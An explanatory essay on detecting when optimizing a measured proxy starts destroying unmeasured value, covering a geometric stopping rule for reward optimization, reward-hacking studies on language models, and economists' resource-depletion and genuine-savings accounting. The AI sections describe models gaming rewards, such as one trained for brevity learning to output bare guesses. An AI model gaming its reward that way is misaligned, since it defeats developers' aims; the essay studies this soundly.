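| 0.9 | 26° | +0.56 | +1.00 |
| 0.6 | 53° | +0.12 | +0.92 |
| 0.4 | 66° | −0.11 | +0.80 |

The observer stops after the third step. The fourth could have added up to 0.80 per unit of movement, but it could also have done harm. When returns keep falling, this stopping point has the best guaranteed true reward of any point on the route (Corollary 1 of the paper). The inequality in the printed pseudocode appears reversed, since it would halt the example before the first step.

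The choice of θ determines how much slowdown the observer tolerates. At 90 degrees, the rule stops training at the first turn, which is the earliest that slack can end. At zero degrees, it never stops training while the proxy is still rising.

The rule guards against passing the net-loss point because the true reward counts everything of value, but drawdown may begin well before that point. In the four-attribute recommender, where the angle is 45 degrees, the return falls from 1 to 0.85 when drawdown begins and reaches the threshold of 0.71 at the net-loss point.

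The rule can do this because it uses the distance moved as well as the scores, and that distance includes changes the proxy ignores. In the table, a step with a return of 0.6 moves 0.6 in the proxy's direction and 0.8 sideways for every unit of distance, and any harm comes from the sideways part. If two platforms had identical scores but one was also losing diversity, that one would have a lower return because it would be moving further for each gain. But the observer has to be able to measure this movement.

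### What the experiments found

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. In each environment, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to make ten proxies at various distances from the true reward. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

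They report no such drop in any experiment with the stopping rule. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it sounds, because the researchers knew the true reward and could supply the correct angle, in which case the theorem guarantees success. The experiments do show that the rule tolerates some approximation, since the researchers couldn't feasibly compute the steepest route exactly and used two standard training methods that roughly follow it.

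The rule lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The random networks had the lowest average loss, and their median loss was only about 0.1%, so a minority of large losses accounts for most of that average. In the grids with a cliff, the median loss was above 40%.

About four in five experiments had no drop to prevent, so stopping early could only lose reward. In the rest, stopping early seems, from the trend line, to have helped only when full optimization would have lost more than about a fifth of the attainable range, though individual results varied widely. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for cases where avoiding a drop is essential.

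### When measured objectives start to trade off

An observer who measures several objectives can instead check whether every further gain in one lowers another. If it does, the system has reached the frontier of the measured objectives. This test needs neither θ nor a measure of policy movement.

A trade-off during one training run is poor evidence of such a frontier, because training may have taken a bad route. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics, with equal rewards for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments). The model's answers first became shorter, then less accurate. It ended up writing bare guesses of about nine tokens and solved 14% of problems within four tries, compared with 48% for a model trained on correctness alone.

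Yet the model could produce many short, correct solutions. When Li and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, the success rate was 45%, and the share of answers that were both correct and short rose from 12% to 16%. The original training had favoured guesses because a guess always earns the brevity reward, while an attempted solution earns the correctness reward only sometimes.

Production economists estimate what is achievable by comparing the inputs and outputs of many producers. Their method, data envelopment analysis, assumes that any weighted average of observed producers is also possible, and that anyone can produce less with the same inputs. The frontier is the outer edge of the resulting set of possibilities. For each producer, a linear program calculates how far all outputs could rise in proportion before reaching the frontier.

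Suppose three clinics have the same budget:

| Clinic | Check-ups per day | Vaccinations per day | Home visits per day (unmeasured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| South | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| East | 50 | 50 | 30 |

An equal mix of North and South would provide 60 check-ups and 60 vaccinations, so East appears able to raise both outputs by 20%. But East also makes 30 home visits, which no mix of the other two can provide. Once an analyst counts these visits, East is on the frontier. A manager who pushed East to provide 60 check-ups and 60 vaccinations might see both measured outputs improve while patients at home lost their visits.

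So the measured frontier can lie well beyond the point where drawdown begins. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement trade off against each other only after diversity and well-being have fallen to zero, so this warning would come too late to protect either. Li and colleagues similarly point out that when training on several rewards, reaching the frontier of the measured rewards doesn't ensure a good result on the true one.

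The estimated frontier also depends on which producers are in the data. If every clinic uses an outdated method, the best of them will still look efficient. A clinic that overstates its output can make the others look wasteful. For AI, a developer could treat training runs with equal computing budgets as the producers and test scores as the outputs. Adding tests would cover more of what people value, but it would also make it harder to tell efficient runs from wasteful ones, because any run with the single best score on one test counts as efficient.

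### Does the stopping rule carry over to language models?

Developers can easily record a language model's reward. The difficulty lies in finding θ and measuring how far the policy has moved.

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the way developers learned the reward, or from expert judgements of the true reward. But experts normally judge answers that the model already gives, so they may miss a flaw in the learned reward that affects only unusual answers, and set θ too small. This is more dangerous than setting θ too large, which sacrifices reward, because it can allow as large a drop as unrestricted training. If a developer's experts can judge quality well enough to estimate θ, their judgements are also a held-out measure that the developer could use to track quality directly.

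Policy movement is hard to measure because a language model can produce far too many texts to list. KL divergence is a convenient substitute, but for small changes it grows roughly with the square of the distance the policy moves. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest reward gain possible at each KL divergence. If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, this gain is √(2 × KL). Gains of 1, 2 and 3 then require KL divergences of 0.5, 2 and 4.5, so the return on each additional unit of KL falls from 2 to 0.67 to 0.4, even if the reward is perfect. Dividing the gain by the square root of KL removes this effect in this case.

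The training algorithm can also cause a plateau. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate the best achievable reward by taking the untrained model's answers and giving more weight to those with high rewards. Choosing the best of many sampled answers came close to this limit, while three common training methods fell well short. The limit can help check whether a stalled run could still gain proxy reward, but it can't show how much that gain would harm unmeasured attributes.

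In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tracked a similar ratio, quality gained relative to drift in the outputs, while a language model repeatedly revised its own answers. The ratio was near 1 at first and fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third round. It fell both for code and mathematics, where their checks found no violated constraints, and for questions of fact, where they found 170 violations. The falling ratio was so a poor indicator of whether anything had gone wrong. The paper deserves limited weight because it gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

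Returns can also rise again. In the polytope they never do, because the optimizer always finds the steepest direction. A language model learns only from answers it has tried, so it may discover a flaw in the scorer late and then gain a lot of reward quickly. Under the stopping rule, this high return would count as safe. The theorem still holds, but the flaw means the true θ was larger than the developer assumed.

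In *Better Call Reward*, the legal-reasoning experiment, the proxy gained about 8 points per unit of KL divergence between training steps 15 and 30. Between steps 30 and 45 it gained about 48, while accuracy fell from 44% to 33%. The rise is even steeper when measured against the square root of KL. These are noisy readings from three checkpoints of one run, so they show only that returns can rise while quality falls. Later in the run, the model's answers filled the 256-token limit while the reward still favoured longer text, and the limit probably cut off the required answer line at the end.

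### Has newer work scaled it up?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the original stopping rule on a language model, but later researchers have adapted the idea behind it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with r, the correlation between proxy and true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. They measure movement with the χ² divergence, which grows very quickly when a policy does things the starting policy rarely did. Their theorem guarantees an improvement over the starting policy when

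proxy gain ÷ √χ² > √(1 − r²),

with the gain in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.87 gives a threshold of 0.5, the same as an angle of 30 degrees. The new condition has an advantage when training finds a flaw in the scorer, because unfamiliar behaviour increases the measured movement. But it compares the current policy with the starting one, so a model that has passed its net-loss point can still satisfy it.

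Laidlaw and colleagues use the result to penalize movement during training instead of stopping it. In their language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16, while the best χ² penalty raised it to 16.94 and the best KL penalty to 16.81. They chose the best penalties by looking at the true score, which a developer normally can't do.

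Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has a given correlation r with the proxy. They acknowledge having no principled way to choose r. In their language-model test, they tried several values and chose 0.4, which corresponds to a very demanding threshold of 0.92. They also found that the network used in the earlier work to estimate movement was undertrained, and that policies still reached states the starting policy never visited. So a developer can underestimate movement as well as θ.

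Developers who stop language-model training early tend to rely on outside information. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that trains up to a target proxy score, which the researchers found by comparing the proxy with a more trusted reward model. *EvalStop* (2026) stops runs when scores on separate evaluations deteriorate. In simulations, 98% of its alarms were correct. Stopping at a fixed point in training or when the loss levelled off did much worse, with either a very high rate of false alarms or about half the recall. This suggests that a plateau alone is a poor sign that slack is gone, though simulated runs may be easier to classify than real ones.

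The geometry may be more useful for deciding when to measure than when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues extend their method by pausing when the return falls below the threshold, obtaining better information about the true reward, and continuing with an improved proxy and a smaller θ. For example, if new expert judgements reduced θ from 30 to 15 degrees, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.26. A step with a return of 0.4 would then be safe, provided its return was the same under the improved proxy.

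## How economists measure the depletion of a resource

Falling returns are only indirect evidence that slack has run out, and they often have other causes. Economists who study natural resources measure the stock directly at the start and end of a year, then value the loss using how much a unit of the resource earns.

### Counting the stock

A physical account records what enters and leaves a stock, as Indonesia's timber account did. A mine might hold 20 tonnes of a rare metal and yield one tonne a year. Ore doesn't grow, so the closing balance after the first year is 19 tonnes unless somebody finds more.

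The balance can also change without any extraction. Oil companies count as reserves only what they can extract profitably, so a higher price or a better drill turns other known oil into reserves. These revisions can be large. According to Repetto, new oil and gas fields in the United States produced over seven times the amount that companies had first reported as discovered. An account therefore needs separate lines for extraction, discoveries and revisions. Someone who saw only the closing balance could miss years of heavy extraction if engineers had raised their estimates enough to offset it.

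Physical accounts are hard to summarize because cubic metres of timber cannot be added to barrels of oil. Norway nevertheless kept its early resource accounts mainly in physical units. The World Resources Institute reported in 1990 that Norwegian statisticians also put money values on some important resources, especially petroleum and gas, for economic planning.

### What a unit earns

*Resource rent* is the sale price minus all the costs of extraction, including a normal return on the money invested in equipment. If a barrel of oil sells for $10 and costs $6 to find, extract and bring to market, the rent is $4.

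*Valuation of natural resources*, a guide from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, explains how to calculate rent for a whole industry. Statisticians start with the value of the industry's output and subtract materials, wages, wear on equipment, and what the money tied up in that equipment could have earned elsewhere. They add back taxes that apply only to the resource and subtract subsidies of the same kind, because these just move money between the government and the companies. Commodity prices swing a lot, so the guide recommends averaging the rent per unit, typically over three to ten years, before projecting it forward.

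Indonesia's timber accounts for 1970 show how economists combine rent and quantities. Exported wood sold for $10.90 per cubic metre and cost $4.90 to harvest, which left a rent of $6.00. Repetto and his colleagues multiplied this by the 10 million cubic metres that loggers harvested to get a loss of $60 million. They valued the 105.6 million cubic metres lost to deforestation and degradation at a lower rent of $3.78, which added $399 million to the loss. Natural growth, valued at the same lower rent, offset $196 million, so the forest's net loss for the year was $263 million.

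### What is a lost tonne worth?

The Indonesian calculation uses the *net price* method, which values each lost unit at its current rent:

depletion = quantity extracted × rent per unit.

Suppose a mine produces one tonne a year for 20 years, each tonne earns a rent of 100, and the discount rate is 5%, so 105 next year is worth 100 today. The net price method puts each year's depletion at 100, so none of the rent counts as income.

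In 1989, the economist Salah El Serafy proposed a *user cost* based on how much of the rent the owner could spend every year for ever. The owner has to invest the rest to replace the mine's earnings when the ore runs out. If n is the number of years left and r is the discount rate, the formula is

depletion = annual rent ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ⁺¹.

Here that is 100 ÷ 1.05²¹, or about 36, which leaves 64 as income. The exponent is 21 because El Serafy's formula includes one payment now and 20 more at yearly intervals. An owner who invested 36 from each payment at 5% would have about 1,346 one year after the last payment, enough to keep spending 64 a year indefinitely.

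The third method compares the mine's *net present value*, the discounted total of its future rents, at the start and end of the year:

depletion = opening net present value − closing net present value.

If each payment comes at the end of the year, the mine is worth 1,246 with 20 payments left and 1,209 with 19, a fall of 37.7. *El Serafy's Template for Nonrenewable-Resource Accounting* (Cairns, 2019) shows that El Serafy's user cost equals this fall in value when both use the same payment dates. It also shows that the calculation still works when rents and interest rates vary from year to year, although somebody then has to forecast them.

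The gap between 100 and 36 comes from different assumptions about what the tonne would have earned if the company had left it in the ground. El Serafy's formula keeps the rent at 100 and extraction at one tonne a year. The company would therefore sell a tonne left behind today after all the others, 21 years from now, and 100 received then is worth 36 today. The net price method is correct if the rent per tonne rises by 5% a year, because the same tonne would then earn 279 in 21 years, which is worth 100 today.

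Economists have reason to expect such a rise, because owners who thought that rents would grow more slowly than money invested elsewhere would sell more now. The extra sales would push down today's price until waiting was as profitable as selling. But equipment limits how fast a mine can produce, and Cairns notes that the rule fails under such limits. Indonesian timber didn't follow the rule either. The rent on primary forest rose from $6 per cubic metre in 1970 to $73 in 1980, then fell to $35 by 1983.

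El Serafy objected to the net price method because it would give a country living entirely on oil a net income of zero, even though that country is clearly better off than a similar one without oil. This objection is weaker if rents rise at the discount rate, because the mine's owner then also gains 5 on each of the 19 remaining tonnes, or 95 in all. Accountants record that gain separately as a revaluation. For most resources, though, a steady rent seems the safer assumption, and the OECD recommends it unless specific policies give reason to expect otherwise.

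The OECD's own formula, which multiplies the quantity extracted by the average value of a unit in the ground, gives a fourth figure. In the example, the average tonne is worth 62.3 at the start of the year and 63.6 at the end, so depletion is about 63. The remaining tonnes gain value because each is a year closer to being sold. The accounts show this gain of about 25 as a revaluation, which partly offsets the depletion and leaves the fall of 37.7 in the mine's value.

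The discount rate also matters. The OECD proposes 2% as a common rate for comparing countries, while the United States uses 7%:

| Discount rate | Net price | OECD formula | Fall in net present value | El Serafy's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 82 | 67 | 66 |
| 5% | 100 | 63 | 38 | 36 |
| 7% | 100 | 54 | 26 | 24 |

All these figures describe the same lost tonne of ore. Nobody disputes that the mine has less ore than before, but how much poorer this makes the owner depends on a forecast and a choice of discount rate.

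### When somebody finds more ore

The methods differ even more if prospectors find another 20 tonnes during the year. If an accountant values the discovery at the net price, as Repetto's team did with Indonesian petroleum, the mine gains 2,000 and loses 100, so a year of normal extraction looks like a large profit. In El Serafy's formula, the discovery extends the mine's life to about 40 years and reduces the depletion charge to 14. In the OECD's formula, the charge falls only from 63 to 53, because the average tonne will now be sold later. The discovery itself goes into a separate account and cannot offset depletion.

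The OECD's treatment is the most useful for detection because the extraction stays visible. Net price accounts can be very unstable. *Measuring sustainable income from mineral extraction in Brazil* applied the two older methods, user cost and net price, to the years 1970 to 1988. Incomes based on user cost were of the same order of magnitude as the conventional figures, while those based on net price swung widely. Diewert and Fox (2016) say the World Bank also used rent per unit as the cost of depletion, but they recommend a more traditional user-cost approach for practical reasons.

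None of these methods fully separates the value of the ore from the value of the equipment used to extract it. Cairns points out that once a company has sunk money into shafts and machines, the equipment and the ore form a single asset with a single stream of earnings. Accountants can say how much value the mine lost each year, but they can divide that loss between the ore and the equipment in infinitely many consistent ways, so the share they assign to the ore is partly a convention.

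### What the Indonesian study showed

The World Resources Institute's 1989 study of Indonesia made resource accounting widely known. It put the country's growth at 3.9% a year after subtracting depletion, compared with 7.7% before. The institute says the work took only about 12 person-months because the researchers could make reasonable estimates from existing data.

The gap between Repetto's two growth rates shows that depletion took a larger share of GDP at the end of the period than at the start. It doesn't quite show what he concluded, that half of the recorded growth came from drawing down natural resources. If depletion had taken a steady fifth of GDP every year, GDP and the adjusted figure would have grown equally fast, however much forest and oil the country was using up. The gap also depends on discoveries, since a big oil find in an early year raises the adjusted figure's starting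 point and makes its later growth look slower.

Repetto also compared depletion with investment, which is a better test of whether a country is replacing what it uses. In most years, depletion offset a good part of Indonesia's investment, but in a few, new petroleum reserves outweighed the depletion. Repetto thought that including more resources, such as natural gas, copper and fisheries, might show depletion exceeding investment in some years.

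The timber accounts also show how prices can hide what is happening to a stock. Between 1970 and 1980, the forest's annual net loss fell from 62 to 57 million cubic metres, but the recorded monetary loss rose from $263 million to about $4.3 billion because the rent per cubic metre rose twelvefold. In 1979 alone, the forest shrank by 59 million cubic metres while the recorded value of the standing timber more than doubled, from $439 billion to $946 billion, so an alarm based on that value would not have gone off.

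For soil, the researchers had to estimate a loss of quality. They calculated that a year's erosion in the uplands would cost farmers future income worth about 4% of the value of their crops. Better seed and more fertilizer were helping production grow by the same amount each year, so harvest figures alone would have shown steady improvement.

### The 2025 rules

Official accounts have only recently adopted a similar adjustment, in the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the latest version of the international rules for calculating GDP and related figures. The previous version, from 2008, recorded depletion as a change in a country's assets but did not subtract it from income. The OECD's *Measuring natural resources* explains that the new rules treat depletion as a cost of production, like wear on machinery. *Net domestic product* is GDP minus both of these costs. The rules make growth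 in net domestic product the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, to be used alongside GDP growth.

The World Resources Institute had called for such a change in 1990 and thought another 20 years was too long to wait. The UN Statistical Commission endorsed the recommendations for the new rules in 2024, and national statistical offices have to put them into practice. The commission is also revising the companion standard for environmental accounts and expects to finish in 2028.

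The new rules tie depletion to physical quantities, so a fall in the oil price alone cannot cause it. Only extraction beyond natural growth counts as depletion, so statisticians record negative depletion when a government closes an overfished area and the stock recovers. When a state owns a resource and a company extracts it, the two split the depletion charge in proportion to the rent each receives. In one OECD example, the government receives 40% of the rent, so it bears 32 of a total depletion of 80.

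Where a country has no physical accounts, the OECD allows a simpler estimate that divides the value of the resource by its remaining life. This is usually a good approximation while extraction stays constant, but it becomes unreliable when discoveries or price changes alter the rate of extraction, which is when observers most need an accurate estimate.

### Exchange value and welfare value

National accounts record *exchange value*, the price a good or service sells for or could sell for. *Welfare value* is how much better off a good or service makes people. Suppose a town pays $1 million a year for water from a forest spring but would pay $5 million rather than go without. The accounts record the $1 million exchange value but leave out the other $4 million of benefit to the town.

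Detecting a net loss requires shadow prices, which are welfare values. If the accounts undervalue a stock, net domestic product can keep rising after the net-loss point. The OECD states that the SNA does not measure welfare, but it also cites work by Fenichel and colleagues showing that changes in real wealth at exchange values can match changes in welfare in some circumstances.

In 2017, the resource rent of Dutch offshore wind was 206 million euros if statisticians counted subsidies and minus 222 million if they removed them, as the rules require. Because the rent is negative, the wind has no value in the accounts. But the Dutch government pays the subsidies because it wants cleaner electricity, a benefit that the market price of power does not fully reflect.

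### Resources outside the accounts

The new accounts exclude ecosystems as such, although the price of farmland and forest land reflects part of their value. Timber in remote parts of the Amazon where nobody logs does not count as an economic asset. The high seas and most of the atmosphere do not count either, because nobody can enforce ownership of them.

The accounts can also miss damage to resources they do cover. Depletion is a loss of quantity, while *degradation* is a loss of quality. If farm chemicals pollute nearby water, any resulting loss in the water's value goes into a different account and does not reduce net domestic product. The OECD also advises against measuring the depletion of farmland because it is too difficult in practice. Accounts that followed the OECD's guide would therefore leave out soil, one of the three resources in the Indonesian study.

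Economists can estimate the value of a stock that they cannot count directly. *Accounting for Environmental Assets* (Repetto, 1992) describes a study of Costa Rica whose researchers had no way to count the fish in the Gulf of Nicoya. They instead modeled how the sustainable catch depended on fishing effort and used the model to estimate the fishery's potential profit. Profits fell as more boats arrived in the 1980s. By 1988, fishermen were barely covering their direct costs, even if their time was worth no more than welfare payments, so the researchers valued the fishery at zero.

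But the researchers knew that the fishery was a stock, and they had catch records they could use to estimate its condition. Their forest accounts covered timber but left out wildlife habitat and the forest's value to tourism, which nobody had yet estimated. More accurate timber measurements would not have revealed those losses. Resource accounting can detect depletion only in a stock that someone has already identified and found a way to measure, and that limit would also apply to accounts for an AI model in training.

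## Genuine savings: adding up gains and losses across all stocks

Separate accounts for ore, timber and soil can show that each stock is shrinking, but not whether the country as a whole is getting poorer, because it may be replacing what it uses up with machines and schools. Genuine savings adds up the changes in all stocks, each valued at its shadow price. Its depletion charge can reveal a drawdown while the total is still positive. If the total turns negative, the losses outweigh the gains, as they do after the net-loss point.

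### Hartwick's rule

The indicator grew out of the question of how much a country that lives partly off a finite resource must invest so that later generations can consume as much as the present one. *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (Hartwick, 1976) shows that investing exactly the resource rent keeps consumption per head constant, provided the country uses its resources efficiently.

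Suppose a country has 400 machines that never wear out and 10,000 tonnes of ore that cost nothing to extract. Its population and technology don't change, and its yearly output is

√(number of machines) × ⁴√(ore used, in thousands of tonnes).

With this formula, the rent on the ore is always a quarter of output. A country with an output of 10 therefore invests 2.5 in new machines and consumes 7.5. After 160 years it has twice as many machines and uses a quarter as much ore per year, but its output is still 10. Its ore use keeps falling fast enough that the ore never runs out.

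Asheim and Buchholz (2000), in *The Hartwick Rule*, point out that a country can follow the rule for a long time and still be consuming too much. Here are two countries with the same machines and ore:

| At the start | Frugal country | Extravagant country |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 15 |
| Consumption | 7.5 | 11.25 |
| Investment in machines | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Ore used per year (tonnes) | 62.5 | 316 |
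| Rent per thousand tonnes | 40 | 11.9 |
| Depletion (ore used × rent) | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| Genuine savings | 0 | 0 |
| How long the ore lasts | For ever | About 45 years |

Both countries invest all their rent. The extravagant one uses five times as much ore, but each tonne earns less than a third as much rent, so its investment still covers the depletion charge. If its ore were valued at the frugal country's price, the charge would be 12.7 and genuine savings would be −8.9. Counting the ore would also have shown the problem, since the country uses about 3% of it in the first year.

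The low price is a mistake, because anyone who foresaw the end of the ore would hold some back to sell afterwards. But an observer with only a few years of accounts can't tell whether people in the market foresaw it. Hartwick's rule guarantees constant consumption only if the country can follow it forever.

Dixit, Hammond and Hoel's *On Hartwick’s Rule for Constant Utility and Regular Maximin Paths* extended the rule from one resource to any number of stocks. Genuine savings, the total value of net investment with depletion counted as negative, must then be zero.

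### From net product to future consumption

The other root of the indicator is Weitzman's *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (1976), which links a country's net product today to everything it will consume later. Net product is consumption, C, plus the value of net investment, which is the price of capital, p, times the amount added, I. In the simplest case, which Mukoyama (2021) derives in *Weitzman (1976)*, the link is

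C(t) + p(t) × I(t) = ρ ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−ρ(s − t)) C(s) ds,

where ρ is the discount rate. The right-hand side is an average of consumption in all future years, with nearer years counting for more. If consumption is going to stay the same, this average equals today's consumption and net investment is zero. For the average to be higher than today's consumption, the country must be investing.

Subtracting today's consumption from both sides leaves net investment on its own. Asheim (2008), in *The relationship between welfare measures and indicators of sustainable development*, proves the general version for many stocks and a constant population:

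q₁I₁ + q₂I₂ + … + qₙIₙ = ∫ₜ^∞ p(s) × C′(s) ds.

Each I is the rate at which a stock is growing or shrinking, and each q is its shadow price. C′(s) is the rate at which consumption changes at a future time s, and p(s) now denotes the discounted price of consumption at that time. In words, net investment in all stocks, valued at correct shadow prices, equals the present value of all future changes in consumption. Consumption here includes things nobody buys, such as clean air.

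For example, suppose a country lives off a fund of 2,121 that earns 5% a year, or about 106.07. It consumes 100 and reinvests the other 6.07. It keeps consuming 100 for ten years, until continuous compounding has raised its income to 110, and then consumes all of its income. Its consumption therefore changes only once, rising by 10 after ten years. Discounted at 5%, that change is worth 6.07 today, which equals the country's current saving.

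*Genuine Savings and Sustainability* (2015) reaches a similar result with a shorter argument. Let V be welfare, meaning the discounted total of present and future well-being, and suppose it depends on the country's stocks. A stock's shadow price is the amount one more unit adds to V, so a slight change in the stocks changes V by the sum of each stock's change times its shadow price. This argument doesn't assume that the country manages its stocks well, but the prices must reflect how it will manage them, so a tonne of fish in the sea has a lower shadow price if the country is going to waste it.

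### The working formula

Pearce and Atkinson (1993), in *Capital theory and the measurement of sustainable development*, turned the theory into an indicator that national statistics could support. They compared a country's saving with the loss of both its produced and its natural capital. Hamilton and Clemens, in *Genuine Savings Rates in Developing Countries*, later derived a fuller version from a formal model and calculated it for developing countries from 1970 to 1993:

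genuine savings = gross saving − wear on fixed capital − resource depletion − pollution damage + education spending.

Hamilton and Clemens value resource depletion at the net price and, for forests, count only the harvest beyond natural growth. They calculate pollution damage as the harm per tonne times the tonnes emitted. The United Nations' *Adjusted Net Saving as a Percentage of Gross National Income* uses the same structure but expresses each item as a share of national income, so that countries of different sizes can be compared.

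The following invented country shows how much depends on the individual entries:

| Percent of national income | Full formula | Education left out | 36% of rent charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross saving | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wear on fixed capital | −12 | −12 | −12 |
| Resource depletion | −9 | −9 | −3.2 |
| Pollution damage | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Education spending | +4 | – | +4 |
| **Genuine savings** | **+1** | **−3** | **+6.8** |

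The 36% is El Serafy's charge for a mine with 20 years of ore left, at a discount rate of 5%. The country extracts the same ore and runs the same schools in all three columns, but the result ranges from a warning to a comfortable surplus.

The education entry is probably the weakest. Conventional accounts treat most education spending, such as teachers' salaries, as consumption. Hamilton and Clemens count it as investment and argue that it is a lower bound on the value of the skills created, because the last unit of skill costs more to produce than the average one. This assumes that schools spend their money well. The United Nations cautions that a dollar spent on education doesn't necessarily produce a dollar's worth of skills. Dietz and Neumayer, in *A critical appraisal of genuine savings as an indicator of sustainability*, also cite Partha Dasgupta's objection that the formula doesn't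 subtract the skills lost when people die. So the +4 is what the country spent on education, and nobody has measured whether its stock of skills grew by that much.

### What a missing stock does to the sign

The theorem holds only for accounts that include every changing stock that affects what the country can produce and every changing flow that affects people's well-being. Asheim (2004) calls such accounts "comprehensive" in *Indicators of welfare improvement and sustainability*. If the accounts leave out a stock, the reported total is wrong by the value of the change in that stock.

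The direction of the error depends on whether the missing stock is shrinking or growing. Suppose the invented country also loses soil worth 2% of its income each year, and the accounts omit this loss. Its true genuine savings are then −1%, not the reported +1%. If the accounts instead omit private spending on education that adds 3%, the true figure is +4%. An observer who doesn't know what is missing can't tell whether to adjust the total up or down.

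Real accounts have large gaps of this kind. The United Nations lists groundwater, fish and soil among the missing stocks, and its forest figures cover only timber. Dietz and Neumayer describe a study that estimated the cost of air pollution in the United Kingdom at 3% to 5% of GDP during the 1980s. Including that cost made the country's genuine savings negative for most of the early 1980s.

Technology is harder to include because it can improve without anyone investing in it. Pezzey's *One-sided sustainability tests with amenities, and changes in technology, trade and population* treats time itself as a productive stock, whose value includes future gains from better technology or export prices. A country with negative savings in the ordinary accounts might have positive savings after this adjustment. But someone has to forecast those gains, and optimistic assumptions can excuse real depletion.

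Population growth can also make genuine savings per head negative, because more people have to share the same stocks. Dietz and Neumayer report a calculation for the United States in 1997 in which raising population growth from 0.8% to 1.0% a year was enough to do this.

Even complete accounts can mislead if they use the wrong prices. In the invented country, increasing the depletion charge by just over a ninth would turn the total negative. Hamilton and Clemens had to calculate rents from average extraction costs, because data on the cost of the last unit extracted are almost never available. The last unit usually costs more than the average one, so their method tends to overstate depletion. They also gave countries no credit for forests that grew faster than loggers cut them. Valuing that growth at current timber rents would have added the equivalent of 20% to 50% of national product in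 some heavily forested countries, including Bolivia and Guyana, even though much of the wood was probably not worth harvesting.

In some cases, growth in net product is a safer guide than the savings total. Asheim shows that the two indicators agree when the accounts are complete and the interest rate is positive, but a missing stock can affect them differently. In the frugal mining country, leaving out the ore would raise genuine savings from 0 to +2.5, wrongly indicating that consumption would rise. Growth in net product would correctly remain zero, but only because depletion there is a fixed share of output, unlike in Indonesia.

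### Why the test is one-sided

With correct prices and a constant population, negative genuine savings mean that the discounted future changes in consumption add up to less than zero, so consumption must fall at some point. Consumption can also fall when genuine savings are positive, because earlier gains can outweigh the falls.

Suppose consumption is 100 today, rises by 10 in five years, and drops by 60 in fifty years, leaving later generations with 50. At a discount rate of 5%, the gain is worth 7.79 today and the loss 4.93, so genuine savings are +2.86. At 2%, the gain is worth 9.05 and the loss 22.07, so genuine savings are −13.02. *Accounting for Sustainability* rejects the approach altogether because of this kind of problem, arguing that genuine savings measure short-term outcomes and not whether a society is being sustained. That seems too strong for negative readings, but the paper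 is right to object to relying on positive ones.

A country whose savings always earned 5% could at least have kept consumption at 100, so its later decline would result from its own choices. But where production depends on a finite resource, today's consumption may already be too high to sustain. In 1994, Asheim and Pezzey each found examples in which genuine savings were positive even though consumption was above the highest level the country could maintain forever.

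Asheim and Buchholz give a simpler example with savings of zero. A country consumes a constant amount for some years, then enjoys a boom in which it uses up both its machines and its ore, and finally has nothing. Unlike in the extravagant mining country, prices correctly reflect everything that will happen. Genuine savings are zero during the first period because the coming boom offsets the coming collapse. If the boom is large enough, even consumption in the first period was too high to last. Prices contribute to the problem because ore is worth less today if people in the distant future will consume little.

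Pezzey showed in 2004 that, under certain conditions, a country with negative genuine savings can't sustain its present standard of living, which is a stronger conclusion than that its consumption will fall at some point. Suppose a country consumes 100, has genuine savings of −5, and is already on the path with the highest discounted total of consumption. By Weitzman's result, that path is worth as much as consuming 95 a year forever. A steady 100 would be worth more, so it must be out of reach, because the country is already on the best path available. With savings of +5, the best path is worth as much as a steady 105. But much of that value may come from high consumption in the near future, so the country might still be unable to sustain 100.

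The argument depends on the country following the best path and on a constant discount rate. Asheim and Buchholz show that without a constant rate, a country can have negative genuine savings even though it could sustain its current consumption. Their example is a country heading for a long lean period followed by a richer future. Asheim adds that the test also fails if a country mismanages its resources. If it invests heavily in factories while leaving nature unpriced, for example, near-term growth could keep genuine savings positive while depletion seriously damages the livelihood of later generations.

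Hamilton and Clemens accept Asheim's objection for economies with fixed technology. In their own model, people keep adding to a stock of knowledge that never wears out, and with suitable assumptions about education, well-being keeps rising along the best path. Whether a positive reading is reassuring therefore depends partly on whether knowledge can make up for lost resources, and we can't tell that from the savings figure.

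### Stocks that nothing can replace

When all stocks are added together, a gain in one can cancel a loss in another. This fits the standard economists call *weak sustainability*, which requires a country to maintain its total wealth but lets it exchange forests for factories. *Strong sustainability* requires it to maintain its natural wealth separately. *Genuine Savings and Sustainability* notes that data can hardly settle which standard is right, so people choose between them largely on belief.

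In principle, it is safe to add up gains and losses even when some stocks have no substitute, as long as the shadow prices are correct. Asheim and Buchholz borrow an analogy from Richard Norgaard, in which a society lives by harvesting a forest. Its descendants may gain more if it lets trees grow than if it accumulates saws. Correct shadow prices would reflect this, because another saw is worth very little when there are too few trees to cut.

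In practice, the price can be badly wrong just when the stock is close to collapse. Suppose a fishery can recover as long as it has more than 10,000 tonnes of fish, but dies out below that level even without fishing. It now has 12,000 tonnes. Over the next year, the stock grows by 300 tonnes and boats catch 3,000, leaving 9,300. If an accountant values fish at $1,000 a tonne, the loss is $2.7 million. If a new harbour worth $5 million is built that year, the accounts show a net gain of $2.3 million, even though the stock is now too small to recover.

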